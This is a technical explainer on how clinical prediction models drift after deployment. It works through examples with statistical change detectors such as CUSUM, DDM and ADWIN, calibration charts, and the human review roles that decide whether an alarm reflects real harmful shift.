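# Detecting When a Deployed Adaptive Model No Longer Fits Its Environment, and Sending the Alarm to a Human for Validation

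## What does it mean for a deployed model to stop matching its environment?

A clinical risk model is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of an outcome, such as death within 30 days or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), from information such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses. Hospitals use these estimates to decide whom to watch, test or treat. Developers build the models from past records. A model stops matching its environment when current patients, or the relationship between their measurements and outcomes, no longer resemble those in the records. Statisticians call this change dataset shift, and engineers more often call it drift. An ageing population, a new drug, a new blood test or a software update can cause it. The model still produces risk estimates that look the same as before.

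The two available defences are a statistical detector, which tracks the data and raises an alarm, and a person, who checks the alarm and decides what to do about the model. How much either helps depends on distinctions that the terms "drift" and "a human in the loop" tend to blur.

### Training and stationarity

To train a model, developers collect records of past patients, each with inputs X and a label Y, the outcome that followed. They adjust the model's parameters until its predicted risks match the labels as closely as possible. The fitted model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, in the population that supplied the records. Developers then test the model on records they held back, and if it does well there, they expect it to do well on the ward.

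That expectation assumes that the process generating the data stays constant through training, testing and deployment, as *The Window Dilemma* (2026), a paper on change in data streams, spells out. Under this condition, called stationarity, every patient, past or future, is an independent draw from one distribution. Held-back records usually cannot test this assumption, because they tend to come from the same years as the training records.

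Hospitals are a poor place to assume that the environment will stay the same. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes hospital records as the product of a non-stationary environment, where both patients and clinical practice change, and adds that a new algorithm may itself alter practice. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, conclude that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated.

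### What can change

P₀ is the distribution the training records came from, and P₁ is the present distribution. A shift is any difference between P₀(X,Y) and P₁(X,Y), and the standard classification sorts shifts by which part of the distribution changed.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the risk for any given input does not: P₀(X) ≠ P₁(X), while P₀(Y|X) = P₁(Y|X). *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices and so admits a different mix of patients. A model with the right P(Y|X) for every possible patient would still predict risk correctly. But real models are accurate for the kinds of patients with many training records and close to guessing for those with few, and the new patients may be of a kind with few.

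In **label shift**, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients who have the disease look the same as before: P₀(Y) ≠ P₁(Y), while P₀(X|Y) = P₁(X|Y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data where 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it marks 5% of patients as positive. The true rate is probably even higher, because a classifier fitted at the old rate should underestimate pneumonia when the image is unclear.

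Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. At a prevalence of 1%, a coughing patient has a 7.5% chance of pneumonia. If prevalence rises to 5%, that chance rises to about 30%. Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) too, but by Bayes' rule it multiplies every patient's odds of pneumonia by the same factor, here about 5.2. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same, but the old risk estimates are all too low.

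**Concept shift** is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, P₀(Y|X) ≠ P₁(Y|X). In its pure form, the distribution of inputs stays the same. The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter gives the example of troponin tests. Older assays were positive almost only after a heart attack, but newer high-sensitivity assays can be positive in a variety of conditions, so a positive result is now weaker evidence of a heart attack. The spread of statins also left older cardiovascular models miscalibrated, because patients with a given profile no longer had the risk that the models had learned for it. Sometimes only the definition of a label changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions chest X-ray patterns that radiologists might once have labelled bacterial pneumonia but would label COVID-19 after 2020.

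These types are idealised, and a real event can belong to more than one. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, notes that COVID-19 vaccination both reduced the disease and changed the link between infection and death. It also describes a software update to mammography equipment that tripled the recall rate of an AI screening system nobody had altered. The review classes this as covariate shift because the pixel values changed. But a given pattern of pixels now came from different tissue than before, so P(Y|X) had presumably changed too. The type of shift a new scanner or assay causes depends on whether X stands for the reading or for the thing in the body that it measures.

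### How fast it changes

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a change by its start and end points. The distance between them is the change's width. An abrupt change has width zero, and one that lasts is a regime shift. American diagnostic coding changed abruptly when it moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. According to the same supplement, in insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, the recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, even though the patients' health had not changed.

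Slow changes, or drift in the narrow sense, include the ageing of a population and the gradual uptake of statins. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that an abrupt change takes roughly days or weeks and a gradual one roughly five to ten years. Some researchers divide slow changes into two types. In one, an old and a new pattern coexist while the new one becomes more common, as when wards adopt a new assay one after another. In the other, called incremental, a single pattern evolves with no clear before and after.

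In recurring change, an old pattern comes back. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses this feature to distinguish it from a gradual transition. Winter influenza is an example in hospitals. If a model discards what it learned last winter in order to fit the summer, it loses information it will need in a few months.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

A risk model can be judged separately on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, which clinical papers often call the c-statistic. This is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted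 risk of 20% have the event.

Suppose a model sorts 300 patients into three equal groups, and a new drug then halves everyone's risk. The drug is not one of the model's inputs.

| Group of 100 patients | Predicted risk | Events before the drug | Events after the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| High | 30% | 30 | 15 |

The AUROC only falls from 0.73 to 0.71, because the groups are still in the right order, so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would see little wrong. But the predicted risks are now twice what they should be, with 44 predicted events against 22 real ones. If the hospital gives an invasive treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it will keep treating the whole top group, whose real risk has fallen to 15%.

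EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery, gradually stopped matching its environment. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Because the formula was fixed, its average prediction could rise only if its inputs changed. This was a covariate shift, as patients had become older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Deaths fell despite this, which suggests that surgery and aftercare had improved and that there was also a concept shift.

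The same review describes models for predicting acute kidney injury that were built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals and followed to 2012. Every algorithm compared, including neural networks, increasingly overestimated risk, even though the c-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75. Van Calster and colleagues regard calibration as typically more fragile than discrimination, which the c-statistic measures.

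A correct average prediction can also hide miscalibration. *Perioperative risk scores* separates calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average prediction with the overall event rate, from the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. A model with a slope below 1 may predict a risk near 100% for patients of whom only 75% have the event, and a risk near 0% for patients of whom 25% do, and still be right on average.

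### Waiting for labels

Both measures need labels, which arrive late. For a model that predicts diabetes within five years, an example from Rotalinti and colleagues, the first full set of outcomes isn't available until five years after deployment. Other labels require a specialist to read the chart, and some never arrive. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this scarcity of labels as the central obstacle to checking models in use. Inputs are available the same day, so a hospital can look for covariate shift immediately, but it usually can't detect a change in P(Y|X) until outcomes come in.

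For example, a hypothetical hospital ward model scores 100 patients a day and flags those it predicts will deteriorate. It makes an error when a flagged patient stays well or an unflagged one deteriorates. Its error rate is normally 10%. On a day nobody knows in advance, the rate rises to 20% and stays there.

From then on the ward has ten extra errors a day. If each label takes 30 days to arrive, about 300 extra errors accumulate before anyone can examine the first outcome from after the change. Random variation also makes the change harder to detect. If errors are independent, the daily count in normal times has a standard deviation of 3, so a day with 13 or 14 errors is very weak evidence of a change.

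A jump of this size is plausible. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and estimated its performance on 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019. Compared with its performance on 2008–2010 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 patients. That is eight more errors per hundred patients, though this change had years to build up.

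### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model keeps the same parameters after deployment until someone releases a new version. An adaptive model changes its parameters during use, and it can do so in three ways:

- continuously, with a small adjustment whenever a new label arrives;
- on a schedule, for instance by refitting every three months to the past year's records;
- on a trigger, when a detector raises an alarm.

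If the ward's model were locked, its error rate would stay at 20% until somebody intervened. Quarterly refitting would leave the error uncorrected for up to three months, or longer where labels arrive slowly. Triggered updating might be faster, but it can be no better than the detector that triggers it. Continuous updating leaves no natural point for a person to compare the old model with the new one. All three updating methods could also make the model worse if the new data are misleading, for example because the labels are faulty.

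Medical regulation developed around locked models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices under a scheme in which the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the FDA's final guidance about planned changes, described the AI devices then on the market as "locked". The guidance leaves room for adaptive models because it lets a manufacturer obtain advance approval for specified modifications. The National Law Review notes that these include both automatic modifications and those that need a human decision.

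### Silent failure and the human roles

A shift matters only if it is harmful, meaning that it worsens the model's errors, or the decisions based on the model, beyond a stated tolerance. Dolin and colleagues write this as M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ and M₁ are a performance measure, such as accuracy, before and after the change, and τ is the largest loss the users will accept. Silent failure is harmful deterioration that continues without anyone responsible knowing.

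A failure is still silent if a nurse noticed odd scores weeks ago but the complaint reached nobody with authority over the model. Missing alerts are easier to overlook than excess alerts, which annoy people and led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Dolin and colleagues add that overall averages can hide decline in a subgroup of patients, that clinicians' checks tend to be manual and sporadic, and that serious harm may occur before anyone discovers the problem. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

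The usual answer is to keep a human in the loop, a phrase that covers at least three very different tasks. The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, lists overriding a recommendation, monitoring for performance decline and validating models under one heading, human oversight.

In **case review**, a clinician checks one output for one patient. This can protect that patient, but it is a weak way to detect a shift. Suppose a doctor on the illustrative ward looks after ten of the 100 patients and learns every outcome immediately. The doctor sees an average of one error a day before the change and two afterwards. But the doctor also sees two or more errors on 26% of days before the change, and one or none on 38% of days after it. Case review is also prone to automation bias, the tendency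 to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The IMDRF draft warns that this over-reliance may develop over time and go unnoticed in early use.

In **alarm review**, a person decides whether a detector's alarm reflects a real and harmful shift. The reviewer examines a chart of error counts or input distributions, and needs to know about events that could explain it, such as a change in a laboratory's assay or the start of influenza season. Finlayson and colleagues therefore divide the work between frontline clinicians, who report changes in practice and predictions that clash with their own judgment, and a governance committee, which monitors the model and investigates.

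**Update approval** means that a person must sign off on a changed model before it goes into use. The approver typically compares the old and new versions on recent records. Clinical skill helps little with this comparison, and if the recent labels are wrong, the worse model can score higher.

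## How does a detector decide that something has changed?

The simplest detector compares each new count with a fixed limit. Factories have long used this method, called the Shewhart chart, for quality control. The hypothetical ward scores 100 patients a day and normally makes about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of 3, so a limit three standard deviations above normal would be 19. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the count exceeds 19 on about half of all days, and the chart soon raises an alarm. If the rate rises only to 13%, the count exceeds 19 on about one day in thirty. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, attribute this weakness to the loss of information from earlier observations, which the chart ignores. Thirteen errors is unremarkable for one day, so the chart would raise no alarm even if the ward made 13 errors every day for a month,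 which would be strong evidence of a change.

Better detectors combine evidence from successive patients. Each time a label arrives, the detector receives a one if the model's prediction was wrong and a zero if it was correct.

### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. It gives each observation a score, the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the observation's probability after the change divided by its probability before. The detector adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

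S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio), starting from S_0 = 0

The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold. On the ward, an error has a 10% probability before the change and a 20% probability after it, so each error adds log(0.20/0.10) = 0.693 to S_t. A correct prediction has a 90% probability before the change and an 80% probability after it, so each one subtracts 0.118. Suppose the next five predictions are correct, wrong, correct, wrong and wrong.

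| Patient | Prediction | Score | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.118 | −0.118 | 0 |
| 2 | Error | +0.693 | 0.575 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Correct | −0.118 | 0.458 | 0.575 |
| 4 | Error | +0.693 | 1.151 | 1.269 |
| 5 | Error | +0.693 | 1.844 | 1.962 |

Three errors in five patients raise the statistic to about 1.96, well below a threshold of, say, 5. When the error rate is normal, the average score is −0.037 per patient, so the statistic keeps returning to zero. After the error rate doubles, the average score is +0.044 per patient, or about 4.4 per day, and the statistic reaches 5 in roughly a day. Because the ward waits 30 days for labels, the alarm comes about 31 days after the change.

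The reset at zero makes little difference over five patients but a large one over a month. After 30 normal days, the plain sum would be about −110. If the error rate then doubled, the plain sum would take another 25 days to return to zero. CUSUM would be at zero or slightly above it when the change happened, so a long run of normal days doesn't delay the alarm.

The threshold sets how much evidence the alarm requires. Xie and colleagues simulate a stream of measurements whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

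CUSUM mainly requires someone to specify two error rates in advance, the normal one and the one to detect. The ward's scores are suited to detecting a rise to 20%. At any error rate below about 14.5%, the statistic tends downwards and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of errors. A rise to 12% would therefore take nearly two weeks to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 5. Gradual drift causes the same problem. If the error rate climbs evenly from 10% to 20% over a year, the statistic has no upward trend for the first five months.

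The Page-Hinkley test, a close relative, doesn't require the new error rate. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the score is the error (one or zero) minus the normal error rate and a small tolerance. The expected delay is roughly the threshold divided by the rise in the error rate minus the tolerance. With a threshold of 25 and a tolerance of one percentage point, the ward's expected delay would be 25/0.09, or about 280 patients. The user still has to know the normal error rate and choose the tolerance.

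### The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

CUSUM in effect picks the single most likely starting point for the change and measures the evidence from there. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for every possible starting point. It uses likelihood ratios instead of their logarithms:

T_t = (1 + T_(t−1)) × likelihood ratio, starting from T_0 = 0

The 1 represents the possibility that the change begins with the present patient. On the ward, an error multiplies the total (1 plus the previous T) by 2, and a correct prediction multiplies it by 8/9. The same five patients take T to 0.89, 3.78, 4.25, 10.49 and 22.99. CUSUM's final 1.96 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 7.1 for a change that began with patient 2. A change that began with patient 1 has a ratio of 6.3, nearly as high, and the ratios for later starting points make up the rest of T's final value.

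*Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) credits the procedure to Shiryaev, who studied changes in the drift of a Brownian motion (continuous random movement) in 1961 and 1963, and to Roberts, who independently studied shifts in the average of normally distributed data in 1966. It needs the same two error rates as CUSUM and also raises an alarm when its statistic, T, crosses a threshold, but the threshold is much larger because T isn't a logarithm. Like CUSUM, it is slow to detect small or gradual rises.

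Both procedures have variants for users who can't specify the new error rate. The generalised likelihood ratio test estimates that rate separately for each point at which the change might have started. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends this test and Shiryaev–Roberts for the more specific task of detecting a change in P(Y|X). For each possible starting point, the detector compares the original model with one refitted to the data since then. A change in the mix of patients alone shouldn't trigger an alarm, because the refitted model would give the same risk for the same patient.

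### Bayesian online change-point detection

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change, by assigning a probability to every possible value. The method therefore doesn't need a fixed "before" and "after". It assumes that the data within a run come from one distribution, and that each run's parameters are independent of those of earlier runs.

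The user must supply a model for the data, a prior for its parameters and a hazard rate, the probability that a run ends at the next observation. If changes come once every λ observations on average and are equally likely at any time, the hazard is 1/λ. With each new observation, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each run length, it calculates how probable the new observation was, given only the data in that run.
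2. It multiplies the run length's old probability by this number and by one minus the hazard. This is the case in which the run continues.
3. It multiplies the same products by the hazard and adds them up. This is the case in which a new run begins.
4. It rescales all the results so that they sum to one.

For the ward, suppose that the algorithm assigns 95% probability to one long run with an error rate of 10%, and 5% to a run that began five patients ago and already contains three errors. With a prior equivalent to one error in ten imaginary patients, the probability of another error under the short run is 4/15, or 27%. The next prediction is wrong. With a hazard of one in a thousand, the probability of the long run falls to 87.6%, that of the short run rises to 12.3%, and a run of length zero gets 0.1%.

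That 0.1% is the hazard. When the hazard is constant, the probability that a new run has just begun always equals that value, whatever the data. A change becomes visible only afterwards, as probability moves from long runs to short ones. The detector outputs a distribution over run lengths, so the hospital needs its own rule for turning it into an alarm, such as raising one when the probability that the current run is shorter than 500 patients reaches 90%.

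Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from drilling a well, three years of share prices and a century of British coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the average visibly jumped. They gave no count of false alarms or missed changes, so these tests only illustrate the method. It suits abrupt changes because it assumes that the data are stationary between changes. A slow drift has no single starting point, so the probability spreads over many run lengths and no clear change appears. The amount of computation also grows with the number of observations so far, although discarding very unlikely run lengths keeps it manageable.

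### The Drift Detection Method

Researchers in machine learning usually want a detector that needs less preparation. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced one of the most popular in 2004, the Drift Detection Method or DDM. It needs no normal error rate and no expected rise. It keeps a running error rate p over all n observations so far, with standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n), and it stores the values of both from the moment when p + s was lowest. Two levels follow:

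- the warning level, when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min;
- the drift level, when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min.

If the error rate rises from the warning level to the drift level, the Drift Detection Method (DDM) trains a new model on the records since the warning. If the error rate falls back first, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm. DDM's alarm therefore comes with a guess about which records belong to the new environment.

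The guess can be useful. In data from the Australian electricity market, a decision tree trained on the records that DDM selected misclassified 10.4% of the half-hours in the last day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all earlier records. But a day has only 48 half-hours, so the trees made just five and nine errors. Over the last week, their error rates were closer, at 19.9% and 23.5%.

The running average makes DDM slow to detect drift after a long stable period. If the error rate on the ward has been 10% for 1,000 patients and then doubles, DDM reaches the drift level after about 240 more patients. After 10,000 normal patients it needs about 640, and after 100,000, nearly three years' worth, it needs about 1,900. CUSUM would take the same time in each case. Gradual drift is even harder for DDM to detect, because the old patients dilute every small increase. According to *Learner-based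 Concept Drift Detection*, a later variant, RDDM, adjusts the threshold to recent error rates and detects more of the gradual drifts, and earlier.

DDM can also be too sensitive. Gama and colleagues equate its two levels with 95% and 99% confidence, but those figures apply to a single test, and DDM repeats the test after every observation. A run of correct predictions early on can also cause false alarms by setting the minimum unrealistically low. Gama and colleagues found no false alarms on a set of census records, where they expected no change. But *What Changed?* (2026) tested DDM on artificial streams without any change and found false alarms at every setting tried, so the result from one census dataset is weak evidence that a hospital could rely on the default settings.

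### ADWIN

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, in 2007. It keeps a window of recent observations that grows as long as nothing seems to change. The algorithm repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points, and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than a cut threshold ε, it drops the oldest observations and tests again. In its basic form the threshold is

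ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the older and newer parts, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false cut. The threshold is high when either part is small, because a small sample's average is unreliable.

With δ at 5% and 3,000 normal patients already in the window, the ward would need about 800 patients after the doubling before the averages differed by enough. A common refinement that uses the observed variance needs roughly half as many. ADWIN needs more patients because it isn't given either error rate in advance. It also responds slowly to small changes. Minato and colleagues note that the number of observations required grows with the inverse square of the rise, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many.

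A cut serves as the alarm, and the remaining window gives an up-to-date estimate of the error rate. ADWIN cuts the window whether errors become rarer or more common, so a user who wants alarms only for deterioration has to check that the error rate rose. River, a widely used programming library, tests for a cut only once every 32 observations by default, which can delay the alarm by up to 31 more observations.

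### The same alarm for different causes

All these detectors can monitor a model's errors, but errors can become more common for many reasons. On the ward, for example, the patients may have become harder to predict while P(Y|X) stayed the same. In the tests in *What Changed?*, detectors that monitored errors raised alarms on a stream with a pure covariate shift, even at settings that had produced no false alarms on unchanged data. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on detectors covers whether a change occurred but not what to do next, and that retraining is the unstated default. Retraining may be the wrong response to a pure covariate shift.

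A detector's alarms also depend on the model it monitors. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran the same detectors on one artificial stream with three different prediction models. With naive Bayes, a simple model, DDM averaged about 238,000 observations between false alarms and missed 70% of the real changes. With a decision tree that learned continuously, DDM averaged about 1,400 observations between false alarms and missed 40% of the changes. A detector's published results with one model are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour with another. Across the ten detectors and 16 datasets in the paper's main comparison, gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones.

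Continuous learning can also cause a detector to miss a change. Minato and colleagues attached a CUSUM detector to an adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees that adjusts after every label and replaces trees that no longer fit. The forest's errors rose after an abrupt change, but it learned so fast that they fell again before CUSUM had accumulated enough of them to raise an alarm. At a threshold of 25, CUSUM missed every small shift, as expected. It missed only 8% of shifts that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points, because the forest corrected for the largest shifts fastest. At a threshold of 50, CUSUM detected fewer than 1% of changes of any size.

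The same mechanism should affect Page-Hinkley and DDM, which also need a sustained rise in errors. ADWIN avoids the problem by comparing windows, provided it tests often enough. When it tested after every observation, it missed fewer than 5% of rises above 30 points, but with River's default of every 32 observations, it missed more than half of those above 35. These experiments assume that each label arrives before the next prediction, which seldom happens in a hospital. Late labels slow both the model's learning and the detector, so they don't obviously remove the problem. A missed alarm can matter even if the model's error rate has already recovered. If the labels were faulty, the low error rate only shows that the model has learned to match them, and without an alarm nobody has had a reason to check them.

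### Monitoring calibration

A stream of right and wrong answers doesn't show how confident the model was. To monitor calibration, a hospital can compare the number of observed events with the sum of the predicted risks.

Surgeons already use a chart of this kind, the variable life adjusted display (VLAD), which plots the running total of expected minus observed deaths. In the earlier example of the new drug, with 44 expected events and 22 observed, the line would have risen to 22. If the predictions had been right, the total would have had a standard deviation of about 6, so a gap of 22 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

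The chart is easy to read but makes a poor alarm. Like the plain sum in the CUSUM example, it builds up credit, as Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, explain: after a good period the line is far from the limit that should trigger an investigation. They recommend a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which never falls below zero. If p is a patient's predicted risk and R is the factor by which the odds of death might have risen, the scores are

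- log[R / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient dies;
- log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient survives.

Unexpected outcomes count for more than expected ones, in either direction. With R = 2, a patient's death adds 0.65 if their risk was 4%, but only 0.43 if it was 30%. A patient's survival subtracts 0.04 at 4% risk and 0.26 at 30%.

Steiner and Woodall compared the two charts in simulations. In one, patients had an expected mortality of 10%, and six died in a row shortly before the hundredth operation. At patient 100, the risk-adjusted CUSUM was over its limit in every run and the VLAD was over its limit in 32%. In another, mortality was double the expected 1% from the start, so no credit had built up. The VLAD did better for the first 50 patients and worse from the 75th onwards. Both charts were slow, because rare events carry little information per patient whichever formula is used. At patient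 200, 32% of the CUSUM charts and 21% of the VLADs were over their limits. Steiner and Woodall suggest showing staff the VLAD while a CUSUM runs in the background to generate the alarms. *Application of Variable Life Adjusted Displays (VLAD) on Victorian Admitted Episodes Dataset*, which takes its limits from CUSUM in a similar way, adds that someone should first check the signals against clinical notes.

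These charts were designed to judge surgeons against a risk model's predictions. A hospital monitoring the model uses the same arithmetic to check the predictions instead. An excess of deaths could mean an outdated model or worse care, and the chart doesn't show which. A model can also start to predict too many deaths. EuroSCORE came to do this by a wide margin, and a chart designed only for R = 2 would never have flagged it. Detecting overprediction takes a second CUSUM with R below 1, which can run alongside the first.

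A total near zero can hide errors that cancel out between high-risk and low-risk patients, just as a correct average prediction can. Separate charts for each band of predicted risk would show the problem, but each chart would include fewer events. Alternatively, Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring a recalibration model, a simple formula that converts the original model's predictions into corrected ones. A change in the formula's slope would reveal these errors. Because the formula is simple, methods designed for simple statistical models can be used to monitor it even when the original model is a neural network.

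### What to compare the present with

Each detector needs a reference, a record of what is normal. CUSUM uses a fixed normal error rate that the user enters at the start. DDM uses the model's best performance so far. ADWIN uses the older part of its window, so its reference changes whenever it drops old data.

A fixed reference usually comes from a period when the model was known to work, such as its validation before deployment. It needn't be large. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed calibration set in place of the unknown pre-change distribution in e-detectors built on CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. They found that as few as 30 examples kept false alarms under control. But those examples must come from before the change.

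The drawback is that a fixed reference doesn't adjust when the hospital accepts a change. Suppose the ward starts to admit sicker patients, the model's error rate settles at 16%, and a committee decides the model is still worth using. A CUSUM that still treats 10% as normal will raise another alarm every few days. Staff may start to ignore the alarms and so miss a new problem. Somebody has to enter the new normal rate, ideally whoever accepted the change.

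A sliding reference makes this adjustment automatically. If the ward compares each month with the month before, the rise to 16% stands out once and then becomes the new reference. The danger is that this happens without anyone deciding it should. Suppose instead that the error rate rises by half a percentage point a month. With 3,000 patients a month, chance alone gives the difference between two successive months a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points, so a half-point rise looks like noise. After 20 months the error rate has doubled, possibly without any monthly comparison looking unusual. Against a fixed reference of 3,000 patients, the gap would have been almost four standard deviations after six months.

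The length of a sliding window also matters, because a short window responds quickly but is noisy, while a long one is stable but slow. Gama and colleagues describe this trade-off for training data, and it applies equally to monitoring. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York that checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients and moved the window forward by 500 at a time. The window only determined which patients to examine. The standard was still agreement between predicted and observed survival, so a slow loss of calibration could accumulate and become visible. Comparing a window of recent patients with the model's own predictions is therefore much safer than comparing it with the previous window.

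Some changes are regular enough to build into the reference. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected value of each observation from known sources of variation, such as the season, and monitoring the difference between the observed and expected values. A hospital could then expect more influenza cases in January than in July, so the usual winter rise wouldn't trigger an alarm, but the same number of cases in July would.

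## How are false alarms traded against missed shifts?

A lower threshold makes a detector respond faster to a real change but also raise more false alarms. Statisticians measure false alarms by the **average run length** (ARL), the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. They measure speed by the **detection delay**, the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. In practice, a shift is missed if the alarm comes too late to be useful. To limit false alarms to an average of one a year, the hypothetical ward, with its 100 patients a day, needs an ARL of 36,500 patients.

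The delay also depends on what happened just before the change. If a chance run of errors has already pushed CUSUM's statistic halfway to the threshold, the alarm comes sooner. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed judging detectors by their worst case, which is the longest expected delay across all possible change times and all possible data before the change. CUSUM's worst case occurs when its statistic is at zero just before the change.

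*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes two results about this measure. Lorden proved that, as the ARL grows large, no detector with the same ARL can have a worst-case delay appreciably shorter than CUSUM's. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any ARL if its threshold gives precisely that ARL.

Both proofs assume that observations are independent and that the user knows the distributions before and after the change. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) points out that the results apply only to the exact log-likelihood ratio, so a ward that guesses the new error rate wrongly loses the optimality guarantee. Which procedure is better also depends on how performance is measured. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison of average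 delays in which CUSUM detected early changes faster and Shiryaev–Roberts detected late ones faster.

### How the delay depends on the run length

Lorden's argument also gives a simple formula for the delay, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. This is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change, and it is larger the more the new distribution differs from the old one. On the ward, where the error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, D is 0.20 × 0.693 − 0.80 × 0.118 = 0.0444. This is the average CUSUM score per patient after the change.

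1. CUSUM is equivalent to a large set of tests, one starting with each new patient. Each test adds up the scores from its own starting point, and CUSUM raises an alarm as soon as any of them reaches the threshold b.
2. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio in each test starts at 1 and has an expected value of 1 from then on. The probability that it ever reaches e^b is therefore at most e^(−b). If it were higher, the expected value would exceed 1.
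3. One such test starts with each patient. Lorden showed that the ARL is then at least e^b, so a threshold of b = log(ARL) guarantees the desired run length.
4. After the change, the sum rises by an average of D per patient, so it takes about b/D patients to reach the threshold.

Putting the last two steps together gives

delay ≈ log(ARL) / D

where the logarithm is the natural one. The table applies the formula to the ward, with a CUSUM designed for each new error rate.

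| Error rate after the change | D | Delay if the ARL is 1,000 | Delay if the ARL is 36,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0444 | 156 patients | 237 patients |
| 15% | 0.0122 | 565 patients | 859 patients |
| 12% | 0.0021 | 3,300 patients | 5,000 patients |

When the error rate doubles, reducing false alarms from one per 1,000 patients to one a year delays detection by only 81 more patients, less than a day's worth. The size of the change affects the delay far more. A rise to 12% takes about 21 times as long to detect as a rise to 20%. With one false alarm per 1,000 patients, the smaller rise would cause about 66 extra errors before the alarm and the larger one about 16. The 30-day wait for labels adds to the delay in both cases.

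The formula is only a rough guide, because e^b is a lower bound on the ARL and the true value can be much higher. With the CUSUM designed for 20%, a threshold of log(1,000), or 6.9, would produce one false alarm in roughly 37,000 patients. With the CUSUM designed for 12%, it would produce one in roughly 500,000, which is why the delay in the table can exceed the nominal ARL of 1,000. A ward that would accept a false alarm every 1,000 patients could lower the first CUSUM's threshold to about 3.4 and detect the doubling after about 60 patients instead of 156.

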